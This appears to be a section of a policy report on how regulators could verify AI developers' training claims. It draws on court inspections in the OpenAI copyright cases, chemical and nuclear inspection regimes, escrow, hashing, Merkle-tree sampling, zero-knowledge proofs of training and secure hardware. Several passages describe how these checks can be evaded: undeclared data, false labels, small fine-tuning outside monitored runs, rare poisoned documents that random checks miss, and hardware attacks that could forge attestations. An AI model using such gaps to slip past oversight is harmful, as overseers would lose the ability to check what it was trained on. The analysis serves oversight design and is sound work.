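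### What the inspectors were not shown

Inspection in the room did not end the disputes over access. After the erasure, the publishers spent three more months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run on their behalf. In January 2025 the California court went beyond inspection and ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers a complete dataset it had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a law firm's account of the order, says the authors considered this subset too small to identify every infringement, while OpenAI warned that a full copy would be stored on a less secure system. The judge let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical details sealed and required an updated security plan.

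Showing an overseer only documents longer than 20,000 words is an example of selective presentation. That cut-off might be reasonable for finding novels, but it would exclude nearly every news article. An overseer that accepted this subset could search it perfectly and still get the wrong answer.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the New York court to punish OpenAI for obstruction. They allege that OpenAI had already searched its training data for their articles in an internal effort called Project Giraffe, but did not hand over results until nine months after it told the court that it could not search efficiently. OpenAI had told the publishers that the Giraffe tool did not do what they were asking for. In its reply to the court, the company defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions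 motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

One of these disputes concerns 78 million ChatGPT conversations that the publishers had spent months trying to obtain. In May 2026 OpenAI said the file had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers call this obfuscation. Even if OpenAI wasn't hiding the file, neither side's lawyers seem to have known what was on the machine, so an inspector should insist on an index before starting to search.

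An inspector can also use the model to check whether the dataset is complete. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that appears nowhere in the dataset, the developer has probably left something out. This works only for text that the model has memorised, a small part of what it trained on.

### Freezing the records

Inspectors can't search what a developer has deleted. OpenAI deleted its copies of material from Library Genesis, a pirate library, in 2022, before the lawsuits began. By October 2025 the plaintiffs were instead pursuing the company's messages about the deletion, which a judge ordered it to hand over, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). In such a case, a freeze on deletion that starts when an investigation opens would come too late, so the duty to keep records would have to begin when training does.

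Courts can also freeze records that a company would normally delete. Magistrate Judge Wang's *Order* (2025), issued in May, required OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Output logs are not training records, but the case shows how hard a freeze can be to enforce. The news plaintiffs say that deletions continued. When the two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations, OpenAI had to replace more than a million because they no longer existed, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The freeze also disadvantaged people outside the case, because it covered chats that users had chosen to delete. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), entered on 9 October, ended OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve logs as of 26 September.

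The court has supervised the dispute closely. By the publishers' count, their request for sanctions followed at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs and put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the main question, whether the training was lawful, was still undecided in early November.

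A regulator would have some advantages over these plaintiffs. It could fine a developer for a misleading answer, and developers have less to fear from an inspector who isn't suing them for damages. But a regulator overseeing a dozen companies could hardly spend two years arguing over each inspection.

### Chemical weapons inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has much more experience of inspecting companies that want to keep their methods secret. Since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, its inspectors have made thousands of visits to commercial chemical plants to check that nobody is using them to make weapons.

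The Convention's Confidentiality Annex tells the OPCW to request only the information it needs and to remove as little as possible from each site. Staff see confidential material only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The country that supplies information can decide that it is confidential. The OPCW then uses three levels of classification, depending on how much harm a leak would do:

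| Level | Harm from a leak | Possible equivalent in an AI developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Some | Names of datasets and suppliers |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial | Filter rules and miss rates |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious | Reinforcement learning tasks and the exact data mix |

Classification lets the OPCW spend most of its security effort on the few documents that need it. It also creates an incentive to mark everything at the highest level, just as companies claim trade secrecy too broadly.

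The Convention entitles each OPCW member to the others' declarations. This helps governments trust the system, but it spreads information about a plant well beyond the inspectors who visited it. An AI agreement between countries with competing developers would have to limit this sharing more strictly.

If someone breaches confidentiality, the OPCW's director-general must investigate and can discipline staff or, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. The OPCW itself is not liable for leaks by its staff, whereas the European Commission had to compensate Stanley Adams. A special commission of 20 people, four from each of the OPCW's regional groups, can hear disputes between a member country and the organisation. As far as the public record shows, no country has ever brought a dispute to it. This may mean that the OPCW keeps industrial secrets well,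 or that companies rarely discover leaks.

The OPCW's best-known breach occurred in 2019, when an internal engineering assessment from its investigation of an attack in Douma, Syria, appeared online. The breach did not involve industrial secrets. An inquiry concluded the next year that two former inspectors, who disputed the official findings, had broken their duty of secrecy. Their supporters regard them as whistleblowers. By the time the inquiry ended, neither worked for the OPCW, so it had few ways to punish them.

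### How managed access works

The Convention's most intrusive tool is the challenge inspection, in which one country demands a search of a suspected site in another. The host country can protect unrelated secrets through managed access, which lets it remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It may also let the inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is not a weapon.

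This last duty means a developer can't use managed access as a right to refuse. It could cover the names of its data suppliers or black out its mathematics tasks, but if the inspector asked whether a covered folder contained hacking tasks, the developer would have to find another way to answer.

Random selection is probably the easiest of these methods to transfer, though the sample has to be fairly large. Suppose a developer has 1,000 folders of reinforcement learning tasks, and ten contain tasks it should have disclosed. An inspector who opens 50 folders at random has only a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Opening 200 raises the chance to 89 per cent and still keeps four-fifths of the folders private.

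The OPCW's portable analysis equipment has a "blinded" mode in which the software compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches, so the inspector learns nothing about the plant's other products. An AI overseer could likewise run a search program that reports how many documents match its list of hazardous terms but doesn't display the text. However, a search can find only what is on the list. For example, Novichok nerve agents were not on the Convention's lists when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Member countries added them the following year.

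Managed access is less tested than its reputation suggests. Governments have rehearsed challenge inspections, but none requested a real one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States also joined on the condition that no sample would leave the country for analysis, which protects American companies but means that the OPCW can't freely choose the laboratory.

Some industries have found even these protections inadequate. American chemical manufacturers supported the Convention and helped design its rules. But when negotiators proposed inspections for biological weapons, the drug and biotechnology industry objected, and the United States rejected the plan in 2001, partly because of the risk to confidential business information. The industries differed partly because a chemical inspector can check for a nerve agent without learning how the plant makes its products,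 whereas a sample of a company's engineered microbe may contain the trade secret.

Inspectors can check some facts about training without learning a developer's secrets, such as how many virology documents the training data contains. But to judge a reinforcement learning task, they have to read the task and its grading rule, which exposes the confidential material itself. The developer can't redact that material without preventing the inspectors from judging the task.

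### Nuclear safeguards

Chemical inspectors mostly look for something that should not be there. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, mostly check that nuclear material is where a country says it is. The country keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and reports them to the agency. Inspectors then count containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and take samples. They also attach seals and cameras so that they can tell whether anyone has moved the material between visits. For each part of a plant, they calculate

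material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

The result is rarely exactly zero, because measurements are imperfect. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent error is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

An AI developer could keep accounts of its data similar to those kept for plutonium. For each training stage, it would declare how many tokens it acquired from each source, how many its filters removed and how many entered training. Tokens are easier to count than plutonium, but the comparison is limited because they are also much easier to copy. Plutonium missing from one room must be somewhere else, whereas a developer can train on a second copy of a dataset without changing the balance of the first.

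Standard accounts are useful because an overseer can compare them. When one country exports nuclear material to another, the IAEA can match the two reports. An AI custodian could match a data contractor's declared deliveries with several developers' declared receipts to learn which developers shared a source. Inspectors in the court-ordered search rooms can't do this, because each company has its own files, names and tools, and the inspectors may use what they learn only in that court case.

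The drawback is that the IAEA holds the accounts centrally. Its standard safeguards agreement requires it to protect commercial secrets and lets it share specific information only with its governing board and with staff who need it. A country can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive plant designs on its premises and leave the documents there, as long as they remain available for inspectors to examine again. A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, allows managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, but the arrangements must not prevent the agency from checking for undeclared material.

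The design of the centrifuges at uranium enrichment plants is a commercial secret, and leaking it could help spread nuclear weapons. Inspectors can make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls each year, entering at short notice. Surprise makes it harder for operators to hide something, and the limit reduces how much inspectors see. An overseer could inspect a developer's most valuable reinforcement learning tasks in the same way.

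### False inventories and disputed leaks

Nuclear safeguards have failed most seriously when countries left things out of their declarations. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while a secret weapons programme operated partly at the same site. An AI overseer could make the same mistake if it checked every dataset on a developer's list but never asked whether any were missing.

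Physical evidence can expose a false record. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Plutonium's composition changes as it ages, and samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency indicated that North Korea had separated it on several occasions. Training also leaves traces in a finished model, but tests for copied text and hidden objectives show that these traces are much less exact.

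Iran has repeatedly accused the IAEA of leaking. After a bomb killed an Iranian nuclear scientist in January 2012, Iranian officials suggested that the killers had used information from IAEA interviews. In 2025 Iran accused the agency of helping Israel, and suspended cooperation after Israeli and American air strikes. The IAEA rejected the accusations. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because foreign intelligence services had their own sources in Iran. Leaks of confidential documents from the wider system are less in doubt. The agency's restricted reports on Iran go to the 35 governments on its board and often reach journalists within hours.

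These disputes show that a hostile developer's false accusation can do almost as much damage as a real leak if the custodian has no records to rebut it. The IAEA's rules also let countries reject individual inspectors, which can protect them from spies but can weaken inspections. In 2023 Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors working there. The Commission therefore had good reason to resist CCIA Europe's request for a formal right to object to experts.

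### Escrow

Escrow suits the many questions about a model that may not arise until long after training, if at all. The developer deposits sealed records with a neutral party, who may open them only if a stated event occurs.

Software companies have used escrow for decades. A customer that depends on a small supplier's program may worry that the supplier will go bankrupt, so the supplier deposits the source code with an escrow agent. If the supplier fails or stops maintaining the program, the agent releases the code to the customer. The contract usually gives the supplier a short time to object, and an arbitrator or court resolves any dispute.

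A developer could deposit its dataset index, filter code, reinforcement learning tasks and training logs with a third party when it releases a model. Nobody would read the records until something triggered access, such as a serious incident, a court order, or evidence that the developer gave the regulator false documentation. The records would survive if the developer later deleted its own copies or went out of business. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted safety frameworks for five years, which is a weak version of this idea because the developer holds the documents itself and could alter them.

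If nobody inspects the deposited files, a developer could hand over incomplete or useless ones, and the overseer would discover this only after an accident. Software escrow agents offer tests to prevent this, from checking a list of the files to building a working program from the code. An AI escrow agent could rerun the filter on a small sample, or open a few randomly chosen files in front of the developer.

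Escrow is also the only one of these arrangements that requires another copy. If the escrow agent can open the copy, a thief or a dishonest employee could too. If only the developer has the key, it could claim to have lost it when the overseer needs the records. Alternatively, the records can stay in the developer's building under the overseer's seal, as the IAEA does with stored nuclear material. This avoids moving a copy but protects the records less well against fire, bankruptcy and a developer willing to break the seal.

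The conditions for opening a deposit matter as much as how securely it is locked. If the contract allows access after a "serious incident" without defining the term, the developer will argue that the incident wasn't serious. If the regulator can open the deposit whenever it has a concern, the developer has in effect handed over its records. A better rule would name the events that permit access, the files the regulator may open after each event, and the person who decides.

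### Matching the arrangement to the question

None of these methods is well suited to investigating a claim that one developer copied another's model. An inspector could take the original model's outputs into the accused developer's search room and look for matches, since the Microsoft protocol allows inspectors to bring files. But the accused developer's engineers would control the machine, and the original developer might not want them to see those outputs. A regulator would have the same problem with unpublished test questions. An evaluator who works inside a developer for months may notice things that a visitor misses, but would still see only one company's records.

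| Arrangement | Questions it can answer | Questions it answers badly |
|---|---|---|
| Search room, as in the copyright cases | Does this dataset contain a given text, test question or trigger phrase? How much did the filter miss? | Did the developer provide every dataset? Which sources do several developers share? |
| Managed access, as in chemical inspections | Is a listed hazard present? Does a random sample of tasks match the developer's description? | Is there a hazard that nobody listed? Does a task that the developer has covered reward bad behaviour? |
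| Declared inventory with checks, as in nuclear safeguards | Do the totals add up? Which developers used the same supplier or source model? | Did the developer train on something it never declared? |
| Escrow | After an incident, what did the developer train the model on, and what did its logs record at the time? | Is the model safe to release now? Is the deposit complete, if nobody has tested it? |

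## Checking training claims with cryptography and secure hardware

An inspector in a search room has to trust that the files on the developer's machine are the ones used in training. Escrow has a similar weakness, because the developer chooses what to deposit. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace part of this trust with checks that a dishonest developer would probably fail. Some of these checks have low enough overhead to use now, while others have worked only on models far smaller than today's.

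### Committing to a document

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 bits, or 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a value. A developer can therefore commit to a document by sending the custodian only the hash. If the developer hands over the document a year later, the custodian hashes it and compares the two values.

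Filing a hash of a record in advance is useful because developers have the strongest reasons to rewrite their records after an accident or a lawsuit. If California's SB 53 made each large developer file a hash of the unredacted safety framework it has to keep, an investigator could tell whether anyone had edited the document since then. The hash would not show that the document was true when the developer wrote it.

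A commitment should also hide the contents, and a bare hash does not hide anything that a rival can guess. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of a table giving the percentages of web pages, code, books and synthetic text in its training data. There are only 176,851 ways to divide 100 per cent among four categories in whole numbers. A rival who knows the table's format could hash every version on a laptop in about a second and see which one matches. Eight categories would give about 26 billion versions, which a good graphics card could try in less than a minute.

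The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to the table before hashing it. The rival would then have to guess the salt as well as the percentages, and a 256-bit salt has too many possible values for any computer to try. The developer later reveals the salt to the custodian along with the table. If the developer loses the salt before then, nobody can check the commitment.

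### Opening random pieces of a dataset

A single hash can cover a whole dataset, but the custodian would need the whole dataset to check it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets an auditor check small pieces instead:

1. The developer cuts the dataset into pieces and attaches a description to each, such as its source and licence. It adds a different salt to each piece and hashes it.
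2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results, until only one hash remains. This is the root.
3. It sends the root to the auditor, who then picks pieces at random.
4. For each chosen piece, the developer shows the text, the description, the salt and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the root.
5. The auditor does the calculation and checks that it gives the same root.

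In a tree of four pieces, the developer could open piece 3 by showing it with the hash of piece 4 and the joint hash of pieces 1 and 2. The number of extra hashes grows slowly as the dataset gets larger. Ten trillion tokens cut into pieces of ten thousand tokens would make a billion pieces, and opening one would take about 30 extra hashes, or less than a kilobyte. Each piece needs its own salt because many of the pieces are public documents. Without the salts, a newspaper that saw the neighbouring hashes could test whether one of them came from its own article.

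Suppose that a share *f* of the pieces have false descriptions and the auditor opens *k* pieces at random. Each piece has a chance of 1 − *f* of being correctly described, so the chance of finding at least one false description is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 1 per cent of the descriptions are false, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false description. This works about as well for a dataset of a billion pieces as for one of a million.

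| Share of pieces with false descriptions | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.00016% | 0.05% | About 1.9 million |

The last row uses the share of training tokens that 250 poisoned documents made up for the largest model Souly and colleagues trained. Random checks are good at finding widespread dishonesty but very bad at finding a few planted documents.

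The auditor has to choose which pieces to check after the developer has committed to the root, because otherwise the developer could alter those pieces before committing. A piece that the developer can't produce has to count as a failure. If the auditor drew a replacement instead, the developer could claim to have lost any piece that would reveal a problem. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) applies this rule about missing pieces in a proposed system for auditing large training runs.

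### Linking the data to the model

Even if every description is true, the developer may have trained its model on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the task of ruling this out "proof of training data". In the paper's method, the developer gives a verifier the training data in the order it was used, the training code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals. A government that repeated every developer's whole training run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined, so the verifier repeats only a few stretches between checkpoints and compares the resulting models with the ones the developer saved.

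A cheaper test covers the rest. Models briefly remember the examples they have just trained on, and predict them better than similar text they have not seen. Choi and colleagues measure this effect for an example *d* at a given checkpoint as

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the developer's account is true, memorisation of an example should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. Testing 1 per cent of the examples is enough to see the pattern.

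The method also has to stop a developer from starting with a finished model and searching for an innocent dataset that appears to lead to it, for example by crafting examples that push the model in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues prevent this by using a hash of the dataset to set both the model's random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character of the data then changes both completely, so the developer can't adjust a fake dataset step by step until it fits.

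Choi and colleagues tried the tests on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. In one simulated fraud, the developer joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another to hide what the second model had learned earlier. The model's weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data. Inventing intermediate checkpoints smoothed out the jump but destroyed the memorisation pattern. They also found the pattern in public models with up to 1 billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones. The new tests require about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, and repeating stretches of training adds to that.

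Extra data is the main weakness, because a verifier can't test whether a model remembers undisclosed examples. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5 per cent of computer code to one stretch of training, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual, but the change in the model's weights was suspiciously large, and repeating that stretch exposed the addition. A smaller addition to a few stretches would probably go undetected. Choi and colleagues say that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, and does not apply to reinforcement learning, where much of the data does not exist until the model generates it.

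The developer also has to trust the verifier completely, since the verifier sees the data, the code and the model. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated set of computers that both sides trust and letting only hashes leave it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, a developer that has made cryptographic commitments to a dataset and a model could prove that it obtained the model by running a given training procedure on the dataset.

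Cryptography can be used to check training claims partly because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer says that *A* × *B* = *C*. The auditor can choose a random column of numbers *r*, multiply it by *B* and then by *A*, and check that the result equals *C* × *r*. A wrong *C* will almost always fail this check. For matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, the check takes about *n*² steps, while the standard way of multiplying them takes about *n*³. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate random checks on numbers that the developer has committed to but the auditor never sees.

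The auditor therefore has little work to do, but the developer needs a great deal of extra computing to produce the proof. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early systems could handle only simple models, such as logistic regression. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, a system that proves every step of training a neural network and combines the proofs as training proceeds, so the auditor checks only one short proof at the end. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) did the same for a recurrent network, an older type of language model.

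Researchers have been able to work with much larger models by proving narrower claims. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves single steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model scores on text that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the model, but it doesn't prove anything about how the developer trained the model.

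| System | What the developer proves | Largest model tested | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every training step | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per step | 0.1 seconds |
| SUMMER | Every training step | Recurrent network, 12 million | 70 seconds per step | 0.02 seconds |
| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning step on one example | Language model, 13 billion | 13 minutes, including commitments | Under 4 seconds |
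| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score | Language model, 13 billion | 131 seconds, plus about half an hour to commit to the model | Under half a second |

These times are far too long for real training. Each Kaizen step covers 16 images, so proving one pass through 50,000 images would take nearly seven weeks. Liang and colleagues give a time of about 15 minutes per step for a later version, but the same pass would still take about a month. At zkLoRA's speed, proving one pass through 200,000 fine-tuning examples for a 13-billion-parameter model would take about five years on one processor. The zkLLMPoT time is also an estimate. Liang and colleagues calculated it by adding up measurements of separate operations on a 512-token input.

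A larger result for full training may exist. According to an abstract posted by IACR (2023), an association of cryptographers, a system called zkDL proved a training step for a network with 200 million parameters in under a minute. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe zkDL as handling tens of millions of parameters.

Other methods avoid proving every training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) and *ZKPROV* (2025) both take this approach, and *ZKPROV* links a model to a dataset that an approved authority has signed. Some earlier systems prove only randomly chosen steps, so the sampling formula above applies to them.

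Zero-knowledge proofs let an auditor check a developer's claim without seeing the data or trusting the developer's machine. Both sides need to trust only the mathematics and the software. But most existing systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one the developer's chips performed. Chips round their results as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The matrix check above would then reject honest work. Researchers avoid this by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, which is acceptable for checking an answer but not for proving exactly what happened in a training run.

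### A proposal for frontier models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a full training run with existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000. They argue that a system based on sampling would add 2 to 10 per cent.

Before training, the developer commits to its dataset, its training procedure and the model's starting weights. During training, its computers publish Merkle roots of selected intermediate results at every step. The auditor also attaches a device to the cables between the servers to hash the traffic passing through them, which makes it hard for the developer to invent records of a training run that never happened. The device mixes a secret key into its hashes for the same reason that a developer salts its composition table. The auditor later picks random steps, and the developer repeats them and proves, without revealing the data, that the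 results match both the published roots and the traffic.

The estimated extra cost is $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run that trains a 405-billion-parameter model. Most of it comes from making the chips add numbers in the same order every time, so that repeating a step gives exactly the same result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. They estimate that a reasonable set of proofs would cost about $326,000. Proving one complete training step would occupy 1,024 processors for about seven hours, so the auditor would request only a few of these proofs.

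Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working version is possible within about three years, but they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the model's weights, in the chips' own arithmetic. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the whole system. The proposal also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. Frontier developers increasingly rely on all three, so a system that worked as planned would still not cover much of their training.

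### Audits inside protected hardware

In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer sees the auditor's test text, which is a problem for a regulator that wants to keep its test questions secret. A trusted execution environment can hide each side's secrets from the other. It is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so the machine's operator should not be able to read its contents or change how it runs.

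*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for testing finished models. The protected area starts a program that anyone can inspect, and the chip signs a hash of the program with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. This signed statement, called an attestation, shows the developer and the auditor which program is running. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in its encrypted test. The program runs the test and releases only the overall result and an attestation linking it to the hashes of the model and the test. Customers can later get a similar attestation that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

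The largest model in the experiment was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which had to be compressed to fit in the available memory. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the 12 cents it cost to run the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor, and was about 110 times slower. Compression lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent, so an auditor would in effect be testing a slightly worse model. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in protection could cut the extra cost to as little as five times and run the 8-billion-parameter model uncompressed. Much larger models would still be difficult, because the protection the researchers considered did not extend across several graphics processors.

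The tests covered only finished models, but the same arrangement could run a blinded search of training data, like the one chemical weapons inspectors use, and release only the number of matches. It would also keep the auditor's hazardous search terms or unpublished test questions hidden from the developer. Someone both sides trust would have to review the auditor's program first, because it could be written to leak the developer's data mix by encoding it in the digits of its answer.

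Both sides also have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, and recent research gives them reason to be cautious. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the protection in AMD's server chips, cites three attacks from 2025 and 2026 that exploit the connection between a processor and its memory. One of them needs only cheap equipment. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone could extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips. An attacker with such a secret might be able to forge the attestations that auditors rely on.

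Attacks that require physical access are especially worrying in an audit. A cloud company has little reason to break into its own machines, but a developer under investigation has a strong motive and may have the machine in its own building. A neutral data centre would be safer, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) covers how to confirm that a protected machine is in the expected place. Attestations also let an auditor reject machines with known flaws, although an update can't recover secrets already stolen.

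Schnabl and colleagues point out that repeating an audit on chips from different manufacturers makes the result harder to fake, but that a flaw in any one of those chips could expose the model and the test.

### False labels and undeclared data

All these methods can produce a valid proof about a misleading set of records. For example, a developer could download books from a pirate library, label them "licensed" and commit to the dataset. The hashes would match, and a zero-knowledge proof could correctly show that the developer trained its model on exactly those books, even though the label is false.

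An auditor who opens a sample may not notice a false label, since a pirated book has the same words as a licensed one. Requiring the supplier to sign the data, as in *ZKPROV*, would help, but the auditor would have to trust the supplier. An automatic classifier could check every document for hazardous content without relying on labels. However, it can make mistakes, and it would not flag the number sequences that passed one model's preferences to another in the subliminal learning experiments.

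Undeclared data is a harder problem. A developer could train on a clean, declared dataset, collect its proofs, and then continue training on a second dataset that it never mentions. Every proof about the first dataset would remain valid. The developer could also start from a model already trained on undeclared data and present it as untrained, unless the auditor checks the starting weights.

To rule this out, an overseer has to account for the computation as well as the data. This is easier in one respect, because a developer can copy data but can't use the same hour of a chip's time twice. A common rule of thumb is that

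training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For example, a developer might say that it trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If its computers performed 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations during that time, the developer would have to explain the difference, which is enough to train the same model on another 2.5 trillion tokens. Failed runs, small experiments or customers using other models could be an innocent explanation, so the overseer would need records of those too.

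Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate how easily their system would detect extra data within a monitored run. If the developer trains on *α* times as much data as it declared, *Q* random checks of the training batches will find some of it with a probability of

1 − *α*⁻*Q*,

where *Q* is an exponent. Seven checks give a 99 per cent chance of detecting a developer that doubled its data, and 49 checks do the same for one that added 10 per cent. For an addition of 0.1 per cent, the formula requires about 4,600.

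The same checks can't detect training on computers that the auditor isn't monitoring. The device on the cables would also miss training within a single server. A small amount of fine-tuning could therefore escape notice. In the invented example, fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used, would take about 0.003 per cent of the declared computation, far less than the likely error in any estimate of the total.

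An overseer could catch fine-tuning done after the declared run by comparing hashes. If the model that customers use has a different hash from the model produced by the run, the developer must have changed it. Developers often make legitimate changes, such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, so they would have to declare and prove each of those too.

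## Protecting stored records from hackers and insiders

Inspections and cryptographic checks reduce how much confidential material a custodian has to store, but they don't eliminate it. The AI Office can request documents under Article 91, inspectors bring back notes and samples, and an escrow agent holds whole deposits. A hacker or an employee could steal any of these.

### From delivery to deletion

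Suppose a developer is sending a regulator the composition document from the earlier example, which describes a new model's data mix, filter thresholds and reinforcement learning tasks. The developer should encrypt it so that only the custodian's storage system can read it, then deliver it on a drive or through a dedicated upload system. Ordinary email is a poor choice because copies can stay in mailboxes for years. The custodian hashes the file on arrival and gives the developer the hash, so that both can later prove which version the custodian received.

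An official then classifies the document, perhaps using three levels like the OPCW's. Splitting the document first helps, because otherwise everyone who needs the name of a data supplier can also read the reinforcement learning tasks.

The most sensitive parts of the records are safest on a network with no connection to the internet or to the custodian's office computers. Each developer's records should have a separate compartment with its own encryption key, so that an intruder who controls every server in one compartment still can't read the others. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls such compartments the central principle for protecting know-how about building AI.

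Compartments make it harder to compare developers, and such comparisons are one of the main reasons to give several companies' records to one custodian. A reasonable compromise is a small shared compartment that lists only each developer's suppliers, dataset versions and source models.

The custodian can also split each key between officials so that nobody can open a compartment alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a neat way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is 42. The system draws a line that has the value 42 at zero and a random slope, say 7, and gives each of three officials one point on it:

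key share = 42 + 7 × official's number.

The officials get 49, 56 and 63. Any two can work out the slope and follow the line back to its value at zero, which is the key, 42. One official alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can have any value at zero. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock. If one official loses a share or leaves, the other two can still open the files. The computer that combines the shares also needs protection, because it briefly holds the whole key.

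When two officials open a file, the system should record who they were, what they read and why. It should store this log on a separate machine, where the storage administrators can't edit it. Someone also has to read the log, or at least set alerts for unusual behaviour, such as an official opening five developers' files in a week.

Officials will want to copy what they read into reports and messages, and each copy needs the same protection as the original. The reading room can block printing, external drives and screenshots. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest giving each reader a slightly different copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. This works well for text but badly for a data mix. The system could show one official 18.03 per cent code and another 17.98, but rounding either figure to 18 removes the mark.

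Deleting a document is difficult because there may be many backups of it. If every copy is encrypted, the custodian can instead destroy the key, which makes them all unreadable. The custodian can keep a hash of the original document, so that if investigators need it years later, the developer can supply it again and the custodian can use the hash to check that nothing has changed. The custodian can therefore delete documents early without losing the evidence, provided that the law requires the developer to keep its own copy and penalizes it for failing to produce one.

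### RAND's security levels

How strict these controls should be depends on who might attack. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts on how to prevent the theft of finished models, then defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Resources for one operation, at most | Examples of added controls |
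|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Approval by several people, a programme to detect insider threats |
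| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The SL3 budget describes a gang. An insider has much less money but already has a login.

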